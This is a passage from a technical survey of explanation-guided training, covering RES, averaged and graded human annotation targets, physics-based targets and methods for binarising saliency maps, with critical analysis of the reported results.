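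People also preferred the RES maps. Three annotators rated test-set maps from 1 ("inferior") to 5 ("excellent"), and the order of the maps varied so that it wouldn't reveal the method. The averages were 4.40 for RES-G, 4.35 for RES-L, 3.95 for HAICS, 3.92 for GRADIA and 3.79 for ordinary training. The differences between RES-G and RES-L and between GRADIA and HAICS were not significant. The reported significance levels are probably too optimistic, because the tests assume independent ratings and the maps being compared came from the same photographs. Human ratings also seem to be a more lenient measure than IoU, since the maps from ordinary training averaged close to "good" (4) with an IoU of 14% on one task and 39% on the other.

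The last experiment varied the tolerance α for RES-L from 0 to 0.3 on the gender task. Accuracy was highest somewhere between 0.001 and 0.1. Every setting, including α = 0, beat ordinary training on both accuracy and agreement with the masks, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the tolerance.

### Where the improvement comes from

The experiments vary only two parts of RES separately, the tolerance α and the kernel that softens the mask. Compared with GRADIA, RES simultaneously adds a thresholded map, a softened mask, negative annotations and the restriction to labelled pixels. Any of these could explain the higher IoU. HAICS is a closer comparison because, as Gao and colleagues describe it, it also uses both positive and negative annotations. But it uses cross-entropy, so the comparison still doesn't isolate the two conversions.

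A better test would start with the absolute difference on labelled pixels only, then add the softened mask, then the threshold comparison, and measure the effect of each addition. Without this test, someone who wants a simpler method can't tell which half of RES to keep.

RES-G and RES-L differ only in their kernel: RES-G uses a fixed blur, while RES-L learns its kernel. The simpler RES-G was slightly more accurate on both tasks. The paper's text says RES-L had the largest IoU improvement on both, but its results table shows a higher IoU for RES-G on scenes. RES-G was also marginally more accurate on two medical datasets that Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2023) later used in *MAGI*.

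RES searches for a suitable threshold during training, but the IoU evaluation binarizes every map at 0.5. A method can therefore gain IoU by raising moderate saliency values above 0.5, without improving how it ranks the pixels. For example, taking the square root of every value in Map A turns 0.4 into 0.63 and 0.3 into 0.55. The order of the pixels stays the same, but the IoU at 0.5 rises from 0.67 to 0.75.

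Something like this may have happened on the scene task. Recall rose from 61% with ordinary training to 83% with RES-G and 88% with RES-L, while precision fell from 90% to 88% and 86%, as usually happens when a map selects a larger area. On the gender task, precision rose from 53% to 76% with both versions, and recall rose from 56% to 64% or more. Larger values alone can't easily explain an increase in both, so RES probably did move saliency to better places there. AUROC or the average IoU over many thresholds would have distinguished better placement from larger values.

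The precision and recall figures also can't cover the same pixels as IoU. On scenes, RES-L had an average F1 of 85% and an average IoU of 45%. Over the same pixels, an average IoU of 45% would allow an average F1 of at most 62%. Most likely, F1 covers only labelled pixels and IoU covers the whole image. If so, the IoU evaluation penalises saliency in unlabelled regions, which the training deliberately leaves unconstrained.

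Users of RES must also decide how much weight to give the RES loss relative to the task loss. The original formula adds the two with equal weight. *Explanation Iterative Supervision via Saliency-guided Data Augmentation* (Gu, 2023) combined the RES-G loss with artificially generated training images and tested weights from 0.001 to 1,000 on CT scans of the pancreas. Accuracy was best at a weight of 0.1 and IoU at 1, and the network did worse than the baseline when the weight was too small or too large. Equal weighting was therefore near the best setting in that experiment, but the scale of the RES loss depends on whether the software sums or averages the pixel differences, so the same weight can have very different effects in two programs.

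### The generalisation theorem

Gao and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for RES. Their theorem compares the trained network with the best possible one, measured by the expected total loss, which is the task loss plus the explanation loss on new data. With high probability:

excess total loss ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × K/mʳ + 2C/√N + 2δ

L₁ and L₂ limit how fast the task loss and the explanation loss can change when the network's output or its gradients change. N is the number of training examples, m grows with the number of parameters, and δ is the gap between the loss training reaches and the lowest loss it could reach. K, C and r are constants.

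The proof assumes that some network of the available size comes close to the ideal one in both its outputs and its gradients, and L₁ + L₂ converts that closeness into a small difference in loss. It also assumes that the average loss on N examples is within C/√N of the expected loss. It uses this second assumption twice, to switch from expected loss to training loss and back, which gives the factor of 2. Going from 100 training images to 400 would halve that part of the bound.

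The theorem is fairly standard and gives no reason to prefer RES. It holds for any explanation loss that changes smoothly enough, including GRADIA's absolute difference, and doesn't depend on converting the map or the mask. It also doesn't show that an explanation loss improves predictions, because it bounds the sum of the two losses. All else equal, adding an explanation loss loosens the bound, since L₂ goes from zero to a positive value.

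Increasing γ brings the smooth threshold closer to a hard one, but it also weakens the guarantee. The steepest part of tanh(γ × (saliency − a)) has a slope of γ, so L₂ grows with γ. In the limit where the smooth and hard thresholds are identical, the bound provides no guarantee.

A more useful theory would connect the loss to the parts of the image that the network uses. *From Attribution to Action*, by Hong, Chen and colleagues, attempts this by comparing three idealised models: one uses the whole image, one uses all of the relevant region and nothing else, and one uses only part of that region. When the background changes between training and testing, the two models that ignore it are less affected than the one that uses the whole image. On data like the training data, the model that uses the whole relevant region does at least as well as the one that uses only part of it. This is a reason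 to want masks that cover the whole relevant region and exclude the background, since incomplete annotations can hurt performance even when every marked pixel is correct.

Hong and colleagues therefore replace human masks with graded ones from a second network, which learns to highlight regions that make the classifier confident when visible and uncertain when hidden. These masks need no annotator, but they depend on the features the classifier already relies on, so they could mark a shortcut as relevant when a person would have rejected it.

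### Later tests of RES

*Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* presents DeepFuse, a tool that lets people redraw the boundaries in a network's heatmaps and then retrains the network with RES-G. To test it, a green star was planted as a shortcut on a third of the training photographs of men. In the photographs used for correction and testing, the star appeared only on women. The original network correctly classified 74% of photographs without stars but only 43.8% of the correction photographs, where it misclassified 77.6% of the women.

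All 12 participants improved the network, which is encouraging for RES-G as a practical tool, but the design leaves another explanation open. The participants corrected photographs in which the star appeared only on women, as it did in the test set. If retraining also used the labels of those photographs, the network could have learned the reverse shortcut, that a star means a woman, and done well on the test for that reason. The participants' networks did beat the right control, retraining on the same photographs without the corrections, so the reverse shortcut probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

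Results on medical images are less favourable. Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *DUE*, compared RES-G with GRADIA and HAICS on slices of CT scans, using a smaller network, ResNet18. Several of them had also worked on RES. The table gives averages over five runs with standard deviations, in percent:

| Method | Pancreas IoU | Pancreas AUROC | Lung IoU | Lung AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAICS | 33.6 ± 4.0 | 76.4 ± 10.3 | 26.8 ± 4.5 | 62.3 ± 14.2 |
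| GRADIA | 36.4 ± 5.6 | 76.4 ± 11.6 | 29.5 ± 5.3 | 58.4 ± 12.1 |
| RES-G | 35.5 ± 8.4 | 77.9 ± 11.0 | 28.5 ± 8.7 | 65.8 ± 17.4 |

AUROC here measures how well the network separates scans with a tumour or nodule from those without, not the quality of its maps. RES-G had the best AUROC on both tasks, but its IoU was slightly below GRADIA's on both. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so the experiment can't show that either method is better. It does show that the large IoU advantage RES had in the original experiments can't be relied on. The pancreas networks had only 20 training scans, and RES had previously looked strongest when training data was scarce.

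## Building graded targets from human judgements

RES makes a graded target by blurring one person's mask, so a value of 0.5 means only that a pixel is near the outline. A target can carry more information if it combines several people's judgements or is based on something that varies by degree, such as how long someone looks at a region or how much stress a metal sheet is under.

### Averaging several masks

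The simplest approach is to count marks:

target for pixel i = (annotators who marked pixel i) / (all annotators)

Two marks out of three give 0.67. Suppose three annotators see the wildflower row. They all feel the importance shown in Map A, but their private thresholds are 0.25, 0.35 and 0.5:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance (Map A) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
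| Number of marks | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Map A's total absolute difference is 1.0 from this target and 1.6 from the original mask. Map B's is 2.0 from both. The average also orders 13 of the 15 pixel pairs, while the original mask orders only nine. The average can't separate pixels 3 and 4 because nobody's threshold lies between 0.6 and 1.0.

In this idealised case, the fraction is the share of annotators whose threshold lies below the pixel's importance, so it rises with importance, but not in proportion. For example, pixel 5 has an importance of 0.4 and a target of 0.67.

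A target of 0.67 can also arise in other ways. If all three annotators consider a word decisive but one overlooks it when highlighting, the right target is 1. If two consider it decisive and the third has good reasons to think it irrelevant, 0.67 records a split opinion, and nobody believes the word is two-thirds important. Redundant evidence lowers the fractions too. If some annotators highlight only "enchanting" and the others only "delightful", neither word reaches 1.

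Chance also matters when there are few annotators. If half of all possible annotators would mark a word, three chosen at random will be unanimous a quarter of the time, and the target will be 0 or 1 instead of 0.5. For such a word, the standard error of the target is 0.29 with three annotators and 0.09 with 30.

Even Muscato and colleagues, who object to majority votes, accept that some disagreement may be noise from mistakes or unreliable annotators. Separating this noise from real differences of judgement requires extra data. One option is to have the same people mark some inputs again a few weeks later. If they contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, the fractions mostly measure carelessness.

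Some projects combine multiple marks into a binary target instead of a graded one. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* merges all the boxes that radiologists drew on a chest X-ray into one region with the value 1. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) likewise assigns 1 to every location inside a box, however many boxes overlap there. This is sensible for boxes. The middle of a lesion lies inside nearly every box around it, whether or not the middle is the best evidence, so counting boxes would mostly measure distance from the centre.

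### Softmax targets for text

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) averaged people's word highlights to make training targets for attention. Its dataset contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, another social network. Three people classified each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If the majority chose hateful or offensive, two or three people then highlighted the words that justified the label, about 5.5 of the 23.4 words in an average post.

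Attention weights add up to 1, but average marks usually don't. Mathew and colleagues therefore put the averages through a softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. In its usual form, with a₁ to aₙ as the averages:

target for word i = exp(aᵢ / τ) / (exp(a₁ / τ) + … + exp(aₙ / τ))

The temperature τ controls how strongly the target favours the words with the most marks. Take a five-word post whose words got 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0 marks from three annotators:

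| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Word 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| Average divided by the sum | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax, τ = 1 | 0.337 | 0.242 | 0.173 | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.2 | 0.808 | 0.153 | 0.029 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

At a temperature of 1, a word that every annotator marked gets only 2.7 times as much attention as a word that nobody marked, so in a longer post the unmarked words can together get most of the attention. If a post has 23 words and all the annotators mark the same five, the other 18 get 57% of the attention at a temperature of 1 and 2% at a temperature of 0.2.

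Lowering the temperature also exaggerates differences between the marked words. At 0.2, word 1 gets 5.3 times as much attention as word 2, although it has only 1.5 times as many marks. The target's gradation therefore depends on the temperature as well as the annotators. Mathew and colleagues tuned the temperature on held-out posts. For posts labelled normal, which have no highlights, they give every word an equal share of attention, as a softmax over zeros would.

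They trained BERT and a recurrent network, an older type of model that reads the words in sequence, with and without these targets. The last two columns measure how well the model's attention agrees with the highlights:

| Model | Accuracy | Token F1 | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, labels only | 0.621 | 0.369 | 0.643 |
| Recurrent network, with targets | 0.629 | 0.506 | 0.841 |
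| BERT, labels only | 0.690 | 0.497 | 0.778 |
| BERT, with targets | 0.698 | 0.411 | 0.626 |

The recurrent network's attention moved much closer to the highlights, but BERT's moved further away, even though the explanation loss is meant to bring attention closer to them. Mathew and colleagues chose their training settings by classification performance, which may be part of the reason. The targets did make BERT less biased. Its score for separating toxic from normal posts that mention a particular community rose from 0.762 to 0.807.

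Grading probably isn't what went wrong with BERT. Muscato and colleagues took the attention method of Eilertsen and colleagues, which also uses BERT, and trained it with binary and with graded targets. They used the HateXplain posts and a set of Portuguese comments about Brazilian politicians:

| Data and target | Accuracy | IOU F1 | Token F1 | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, binary | 0.696 | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 |
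| English, graded | 0.684 | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Portuguese, binary | 0.904 | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| Portuguese, graded | 0.909 | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.814 |

Muscato and colleagues conclude from all their experiments that softer targets generally do better, but the results of this comparison are more mixed. The graded targets improved two of the three agreement scores on the English posts and worsened all three on the Portuguese comments. One possible reason is that the annotators disagreed less in Portuguese, so averaging added less information. Their agreement on which words to mark was 0.62 in Portuguese and 0.49 in English, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

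The comparison also changes more than the target, because the graded version learned from graded class labels, such as 67% hateful and 33% offensive, and used a different loss. Each result comes from a single random seed. On the English posts, a version that learned from randomly sampled words had the highest IOU F1, at 0.557, so small differences in that score probably mean little.

### Averaged image annotations

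In *CYBORG*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2021) used averaged human annotations to train detectors of computer-generated faces. They showed 363 people pairs of faces, one real and one synthetic, and asked them to identify the real or the fake one and highlight the regions that supported their choice. They discarded the annotations from wrong answers, combined the rest with equal weight, blurred the result and rescaled it to between 0 and 1. This produced graded targets for 1,821 images.

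During training, they compare each target with the network's CAM map, which needs no extra backward pass, unlike Grad-CAM:

total loss = 0.5 × (squared distance between target and map) + 0.5 × task loss

Discarding the wrong answers is an easy way to control quality, but it removes fewer bad annotations than it seems to. Participants were right 69.2% of the time, and guessing alone would give 50%. If everyone either recognised the fake or guessed, then 38% of the answers came from recognition and 31% were lucky guesses. Lucky guesses would then account for about 45% of the annotations that Boyd and colleagues kept.

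The rescaling also loses information about how many annotators marked a region. If only three of eight annotators marked a region in one image, but no other region there has more marks, it gets a 1, the same as a region that all eight marked in another image.

Even so, Boyd and colleagues found that training with the human maps produced significantly more accurate models than ordinary training. They tested four network architectures on synthetic faces from six generators, five of which had supplied no training images. Even with seven times as many images, ordinary training did not outperform training with the human maps. The human maps also worked better than software-generated masks of the parts of the face, so people's judgements evidently contain information beyond the face's location. Testing whether the grading matters would require comparing the graded maps with majority-vote masks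 from the same annotators.

Training can also use the number of marks to alter the images instead of the loss. *Human-Aided Saliency Maps Improve Generalization of Deep Learning* (2021) blurs a region of an image more the fewer people marked it. Cutting out regions with a binary mask would leave sharp edges, which the network might learn as image features.

### Modelling the annotators

Equal weighting treats careful and careless annotators alike. MAGI, the method that Zhang and colleagues developed for medical scans, tries to learn how each person draws. It also allows for missing masks and assumes that nobody knows who drew which one. Their lung scans have masks from up to four radiologists. Training repeats four steps:

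1. **Generate a mask for each annotator.** Each annotator has a vector, a short list of numbers that starts out random. A generator network combines this vector with features of the scan and of the consensus mask, and predicts the mask that this annotator would draw.
2. **Match the real masks to the generated ones.** MAGI pairs them so that the total absolute difference is as small as possible, and uses each generated mask at most once.
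3. **Improve the generator.** Training reduces the remaining difference within each pair and updates both the generator and the annotators' vectors.
4. **Train the classifier.** The explanation loss compares the classifier's Grad-CAM map with all the generated masks, including those of annotators who never saw the scan.

Suppose a scan has one tight mask and one loose mask. The tight mask differs from generated masks 1 and 2 by 0.5 and 1.5, and the loose mask differs by 1.9 and 0.7. Pairing the tight mask with mask 1 and the loose mask with mask 2 gives a total difference of 1.2. The opposite pairing gives 3.4, so MAGI uses the first pairing. Repeating this over many scans lets each vector specialise. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, one simulated annotator consistently draws small outlines and another draws large ones.

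The explanation loss in the last step gives each annotator a learned weight w, and the weights add up to 1:

explanation loss = sum over annotators of w × |generated mask − saliency map|

This formula behaves more like a weighted vote than a weighted average, because the absolute difference favours the majority label. If annotators with a combined weight of 0.7 mark a pixel and the others don't, the loss is lowest at a saliency of 1, whereas averaging the masks first would give a target of 0.7. MAGI's effective target is graded only where the generated masks contain intermediate values.

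Zhang and colleagues intend the weights to favour annotators who make fewer errors. But the loss falls fastest when all the weight shifts to whoever agrees best with the classifier's current saliency map, so a careful radiologist who disagrees with a bad classifier would lose influence.

A test of MAGI added artificial noise by moving the edges of the masks inwards or outwards, then measured how close MAGI's combined masks came to a reference mask. The squared error was 32.5% lower on pancreas scans and 24.6% lower on lung scans than with a simple consensus of the noisy masks. The reference was binary, with each pixel set to 1 if at least half of the masks included it. The experiment therefore shows that MAGI can clean up noisy outlines, but not that it can estimate degrees of importance.

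For classification, they trained on 100 lung images and 40 pancreas scans. All figures are percentages:

| Method | Pancreas accuracy | Pancreas AUROC | Lung accuracy | Lung AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 85.09 | 96.06 | 66.40 | 71.79 |
| Consensus mask | 88.79 | 95.59 | 67.44 | 72.29 |
| One random mask at a time | 86.44 | 96.92 | 66.84 | 72.24 |
| RES-G | 89.89 | 96.74 | 68.56 | 74.73 |
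| MAGI | 90.05 | 96.91 | 69.00 | 74.23 |

MAGI had the best accuracy on both tasks, but it led RES-G by 0.16 points on the pancreas scans, which is less than half a scan in a test set of about 281. On the lungs it led by about 11 images out of 2,400, and RES-G had the better AUROC. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between runs.

The results table may also contain a copying error, since HAICS and the random-mask method have identical pancreas scores on all five measures. The improvement over training on labels alone is larger and more believable, but a simple consensus mask achieves most of it on the pancreas scans.

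### Gaze and clicks

Recorded behaviour can provide graded data without anyone rating anything. For example, an eye tracker measures how long someone looks at each region, and each region's share of viewing time can serve as its target.

Viewing time is a doubtful measure of importance, however. A radiologist may look longest at a harmless shadow because it takes a while to rule out, and recognise an obvious tumour at a glance. Gaze can still reveal clues that people use but cannot name.

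*VISER* (2026) compares hand annotations, eye tracking and segmentation maps as training signals for detecting fake irises presented to a scanner. It cites evidence that hand annotations often cover different areas from eye fixations. It also suggests that models trained on hand annotations may rely too much on meaningful features and miss subtler visual cues.

Mouse-based tasks are a cheaper substitute for eye tracking. In BubbleView, participants see a blurred image and click to reveal small circles of it in full detail. In ClickMe, a player paints over the parts of a picture that best identify an object, and a neural network classifies the object from those parts. In both cases, counting how many people reveal each pixel produces a graded map.

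A BubbleView click shows where someone wanted more detail, so a large flower that is recognisable through the blur may get few clicks. ClickMe comes closer to an explanation because players choose what someone else would need to see. But players also learn which parts help their partner, a neural network, and those aren't necessarily the parts a person would use.

### Targets from physics

In a few fields, a graded target can come directly from theory. Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025), in *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, trained a network to find the tip of a fatigue crack in an aluminium sheet from a map of how far each point on the surface moved under load. With ordinary training, the network relied on the area along the crack itself, where such measurements often contain errors. On physical grounds, it should rely on the stress field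 around the tip.

A standard formula, the Williams series, describes this field. Close to the tip, its largest term is proportional to 1/√r, where r is the distance from the tip, so the stress doubles when the distance falls to a quarter. Talies and colleagues combine the stresses in different directions into one value per point and derive two targets from it:

binary target = 1 if stress > 162 MPa, otherwise 0

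graded target = (stress − 75 MPa) / (162 MPa − 75 MPa), limited to values between 0 and 1

A point with a stress of 100 MPa gets 0 in the binary target and 0.29 in the graded one. People still mark each crack tip by hand. The field around the tip has the same shape and strength in every sample, because Talies and colleagues fitted the formula once instead of separately for each load.

They trained ten networks with each of these targets, ten with each of two deliberately misleading targets in the corners of the image, and ten with no explanation loss. The main test used 102 samples from an experiment with a different geometry and load. Reliability is the share of samples in which the network marks exactly one connected region as the tip. The deletion score measures how much of the prediction remains when noise covers the most salient pixels, so a lower score means a more faithful map.

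| Target | Validation loss | Reliability in the new experiment | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary stress field | 0.67 | 0.94 ± 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Graded stress field | 0.67 | 0.67 ± 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Binary, misleading | 0.70 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Graded, misleading | 0.72 | 0.85 ± 0.08 | 0.55 |
| None | 0.72 | 0.86 ± 0.12 | 0.60 |

Both physical targets improved the validation loss and made the maps more faithful. But the graded target was much less reliable than the binary one in the new experiment (p = 0.002), and on average less reliable than using no target. This weakens the case that graded targets are better because they keep more information.

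The two targets also differ in size. If only the 1/√r term mattered, the 75 MPa boundary would be 4.7 times as far from the tip as the 162 MPa boundary, and the graded target would cover about 22 times the area. Stress far from the tip depends more on the shape of the sheet, which changed in the new experiment. The graded target may therefore have done badly because it was too broad. A binary target with a 75 MPa cut-off would help to test this.

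Reliability is also a limited measure, since a network can mark a single region in the wrong place. Talies and colleagues used it because the new samples had no labels. They also acknowledge that few tasks have a suitable theory to draw on.

### Filling in missing annotations

Missing masks are a particular problem in 3D scans, where annotators usually outline only a few slices. DUE, the method of Zhao and colleagues, uses a diffusion model, which generates images from random noise, to fill the gap between two outlined slices. Each run gives a slightly different result, and the variance of each voxel (3D pixel) across runs measures its uncertainty. DUE then multiplies the filled-in mask by a weight that is lower for more uncertain voxels.

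The resulting graded target expresses uncertainty, not importance. But a low weight lowers the target itself, so the target treats uncertain voxels as unimportant. Applying the weight to the loss instead would constrain the model's saliency less at those voxels.

With 20 pancreas training scans, DUE had an IoU of 51.2%, compared with 36.9% for the same 3D network trained to match the available annotations directly. On lung scans, the figures were 33.3% and 31.5%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the additional slices.

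*MEGL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had region annotations for only 402 of the 4,790 images in one dataset. For the rest, it used the average of the existing annotations as the target and penalised the KL divergence between the saliency map and this average. The average mostly records where relevant objects tend to be, so it gives the model the wrong target when the object is somewhere unusual. Adding this term raised accuracy from 73.99% to 74.13% with a convolutional network and from 82.34% to 83.17% with a vision transformer.

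### Coarse, fine or repeated masks

Three masks per image cost three times as much as one, so a fair test of averaging would keep the total cost constant. The recent studies that consider cost mostly concern segmentation, where masks are the ordinary labels for training a network to outline objects.

*Do Instance Priors Help Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation?* (2026) estimates that 100 street photographs take 150 hours to outline finely, 11.6 hours to outline coarsely and 3.6 hours to mark with scribbles. In its experiments, 109 hours of scribbles led to about the same performance as 4,463 hours of fine outlines. The method uses another segmentation model to improve rough labels, so scribbles may be less effective without one.

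*Can Unsupervised Segmentation Reduce Annotation Costs for Video Semantic Segmentation?* (2026) reports that adding 20,000 coarsely outlined images to 2,975 finely outlined ones gave much worse results than using the fine ones alone. With the total fixed at 2,975 images, an equal mixture still worked reasonably well. A fine outline takes 90 minutes and a coarse one takes 7, so the mixture takes about 54% of the time needed to outline every image finely. By contrast, *Semantic segmentation with coarse annotations* (2025) cites earlier research that recommends spending more time on coarse outlines than on fine ones, because this produces more training images.

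*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) measured how much models rely on irrelevant cues and found that replacing boxes with exact masks usually changed its scores by less than 0.05, except for diagonal or thin objects, which fill little of their box. Exact masks are probably even less worthwhile for explanation losses, because Grad-CAM's cells are too coarse to follow an exact border.

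None of these studies tests whether graded explanation targets are worth their extra cost. A project that can afford 300 masks could annotate 300 images once or 100 images three times. It could also annotate 50 images three times and 150 once, to see how much the annotators disagree before paying for more repeated masks.

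## Making the model's explanation binary

Researchers can make the model's explanation binary so that it can be compared with an ordinary human mask, instead of using graded targets to bring the human marks closer to a saliency map. This needs no extra annotations, but researchers have to decide how much of the input to select, and the selection step blocks the gradients needed for training.

### Keeping a fixed share of the pixels

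The simplest rule turns a fixed share of the highest saliency values into 1 and the rest into 0. The top half of Map A is pixels 3, 4 and 5, which is exactly the mask. Only the ranking matters, so dividing by the maximum or min–max rescaling makes no difference. But half is the right share here only because the flower fills half of the row:

| Share of Map A kept | Pixels selected | Selected pixels inside the mask | IoU |
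|---|---|---|---|
| Top third | 3, 4 | 100% | 0.67 |
| Top half | 3, 4, 5 | 100% | 1 |
| Top two-thirds | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 75% | 0.75 |

The mismatch can be much larger in a real photograph. If the mask covers 10% of the image and the rule selects half the pixels, at least four out of five selected pixels lie outside the mask, however good the map is. If the mask covers 80% of the image, at least three-eighths of the mask stays unselected, even when every selected pixel lies inside it.

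Thresholding can also fail when values are tied. The median of Map B is 0, so a rule that keeps every value at or above the median selects all six pixels. This can easily happen with Grad-CAM because its ReLU step sets many cells to exactly 0.

During training, a loss could use the human mask to select as many pixels as the annotator marked. A new image has no mask, so the model has to supply the cut-off. *AutoThreshold* (2026) does this for ordinary segmentation. It predicts how many pixels each possible threshold would select correctly, select wrongly or miss in a given image, then picks the threshold with the best expected score. The method doesn't seem specific to segmentation, but learning these predictions requires human masks.

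### Half of every chest X-ray

In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey used a fixed share during training. Their data came from VinDr-CXR, a collection of more than 18,000 chest X-rays on which radiologists drew boxes around abnormalities. They made seven yes-or-no tasks from it, one for each of the most common conditions, each with about 1,000 to 3,000 positive images and an equal number of negative ones.

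For each positive image, they merge the boxes into one mask, compute a Grad-CAM map and keep its top 50%:

explanation loss = 1 − (selected pixels inside the boxes) / (selected pixels)

The total loss is the classification loss plus the explanation loss, weighted by 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The explanation loss doesn't require the map to fill a box, because a box often contains mostly normal tissue. Faruqui and Dubey report that 50% gave more promising results than the other shares they tried.

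Median test accuracy stayed about the same at all four weights, but as the weight rose, mean accuracy fell slightly and the results became more variable. At higher weights, a larger share of the total saliency fell inside the boxes, improving the energy score. But fewer of the top 50% of pixels fell inside the boxes, and the maps missed more boxes altogether, even though a box counted as found if the map selected just 1% of it.

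The drop in the top 50% is odd because the explanation loss is meant to increase that share. The cause may be how gradients pass through the threshold, which the paper does not explain. Its formula uses a hard step with no substitute for the step's gradient, so taken literally, the explanation loss would have no effect on training. The maps did change, so the software probably does something else. It may, for example, multiply the selection by the original graded values, which would let gradients through. That loss would be close to an energy score and would fit the results better than the printed formula.

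Faruqui and Dubey also compared seven versions of the loss, which differ in the output that Grad-CAM explains. One version uses only the raw score for the disease and produced poor maps. The other six use the difference between the two classes' raw scores or probabilities, either unchanged, as an absolute value, or squared. The squared difference in raw scores gave the most consistent maps, which they attribute to stronger and more informative gradients.

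This explanation is doubtful. If the scores differ by 3, squaring the difference multiplies every derivative by 6, and rescaling the map removes that factor. The same applies to the other versions, so in exact arithmetic all six give the same map whenever the network favours the disease. When it favours "no disease", the absolute and squared versions reverse the sign of the derivatives and highlight evidence against the disease. The differences in results must come from those images, from rounding errors at extreme probabilities or from chance.

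*Learning With Explanations*, a later thesis by Faruqui (2026), reports that explanation-aware training improved localisation by a factor of 3 to 7 on yes-or-no tasks and 2 to 6 when one model predicted several diseases. The method did not reduce predictive performance and worked with both transformers and convolutional networks.

### Getting gradients past a hard step

Suppose pixel 6 in Map A had a saliency of 0.45. The top half would then be pixels 3, 4 and 6, and the explanation loss would be 1/3. The loss stays at 1/3 until pixel 6's saliency drops below pixel 5's, which is 0.40, and then jumps to 0. The loss is flat on both sides of the jump, so training has no gradient to follow. RES avoids this problem with its smooth tanh curve.

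A cruder remedy is the straight-through estimator. It applies the hard step when computing the loss, but computes gradients as if the step had returned its input unchanged, with a slope of 1. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013), which credits the idea to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, acknowledges that the resulting gradient is biased. The gradient has the right sign for a single layer of neurons, but not necessarily for deeper networks.

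In the example, the bias in straight-through gradients would make training keep suppressing the background after reaching its goal. With pixels 3, 4 and 6 selected, the gradients sensibly push each marked pixel up with a strength of 1/9 and each unmarked pixel down with a strength of 2/9. But once the selection matches the mask and the loss is 0, they still push every unmarked pixel down, now with a strength of 1/3.

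*A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the name "straight-through" also has two meanings. Some papers use it for any step treated as if its slope were 1, and others use it for an estimator derived for neurons that switch on at random. A paper that reports "straight-through gradients" should state which it used.

Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *EXP-CAM*, use straight-through gradients to explain classifiers that are already trained. For each image, a small network learns a binary mask that preserves the classifier's prediction and internal activity when everything outside the mask is hidden. One term of its loss discourages intermediate values:

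binarisation loss = sum over pixels of |m − m²|, where m is the mask value

A pixel adds 0.25 to the penalty when its mask value is 0.5 and nothing when the value is 0 or 1. Another term penalises the mask's area. For a photograph of a dog, the final mask kept about 5% of the pixels, and the classifier's confidence rose from 0.26 to 0.53.

The size of such a mask depends heavily on the settings. Without the area penalty, the mask grew to cover the whole dog, and the penalty's weight ranges from 5.3 to 80 in the published examples. Comparing the mask with a human outline therefore partly measures the researcher's choice of weight.

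A third remedy replaces the hard selection with a soft one that keeps the same total. *Differentiable Fast Top-K Selection for Large-Scale Recommendation* (2025) describes the general form:

soft selection of pixel i = S(saliency of pixel i − θ)

S is a smooth S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the software chooses the threshold θ so that the selections add up to the required number of pixels. With a logistic curve and a total of 3, Map A gives:

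| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Gentle curve (temperature 0.1) | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Steep curve (temperature 0.02) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The steep curve is nearly binary, but almost all of its gradient is at pixels 5 and 6. The gentle curve spreads the gradient more widely but is further from binary. All the pixels share one threshold, so raising one pixel's value lowers the others, as *LaPrune* (2026) notes. *Fast LapSum* (2026) makes this kind of selection fast enough to be practical for millions of values.

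### Masks drawn at random

Some text models select words as part of the prediction, with one network choosing words and a second classifying the text from those words alone. In the original version, the first network gives each word a probability of being chosen, then uses it to draw a 0 or 1 at random. Gradients can't flow through the draw, so training estimates them from sampled selections with a method called REINFORCE, which tends to be noisy.

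Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replace the draw with one that can give exactly 0, exactly 1 or something in between. They call it HardKuma, after the Kumaraswamy distribution on which it is based. The first network predicts two positive numbers, a and b, for each word, and the draw has three steps:

1. Draw u evenly between 0 and 1, and compute k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a).
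2. Stretch the result beyond both ends: t = l + (r − l) × k, for example with l = −0.1 and r = 1.1.
3. Cut off the excess: h = 0 if t is below 0, h = 1 if t is above 1, and otherwise h = t.

With a = b = 0.5, a draw of u = 0.1 gives t = −0.06, so h = 0. A draw of 0.5 gives h = 0.58, and a draw of 0.9 gives t = 1.08, so h = 1. With these settings, a word gets exactly 0 about 16% of the time and exactly 1 about 21% of the time.

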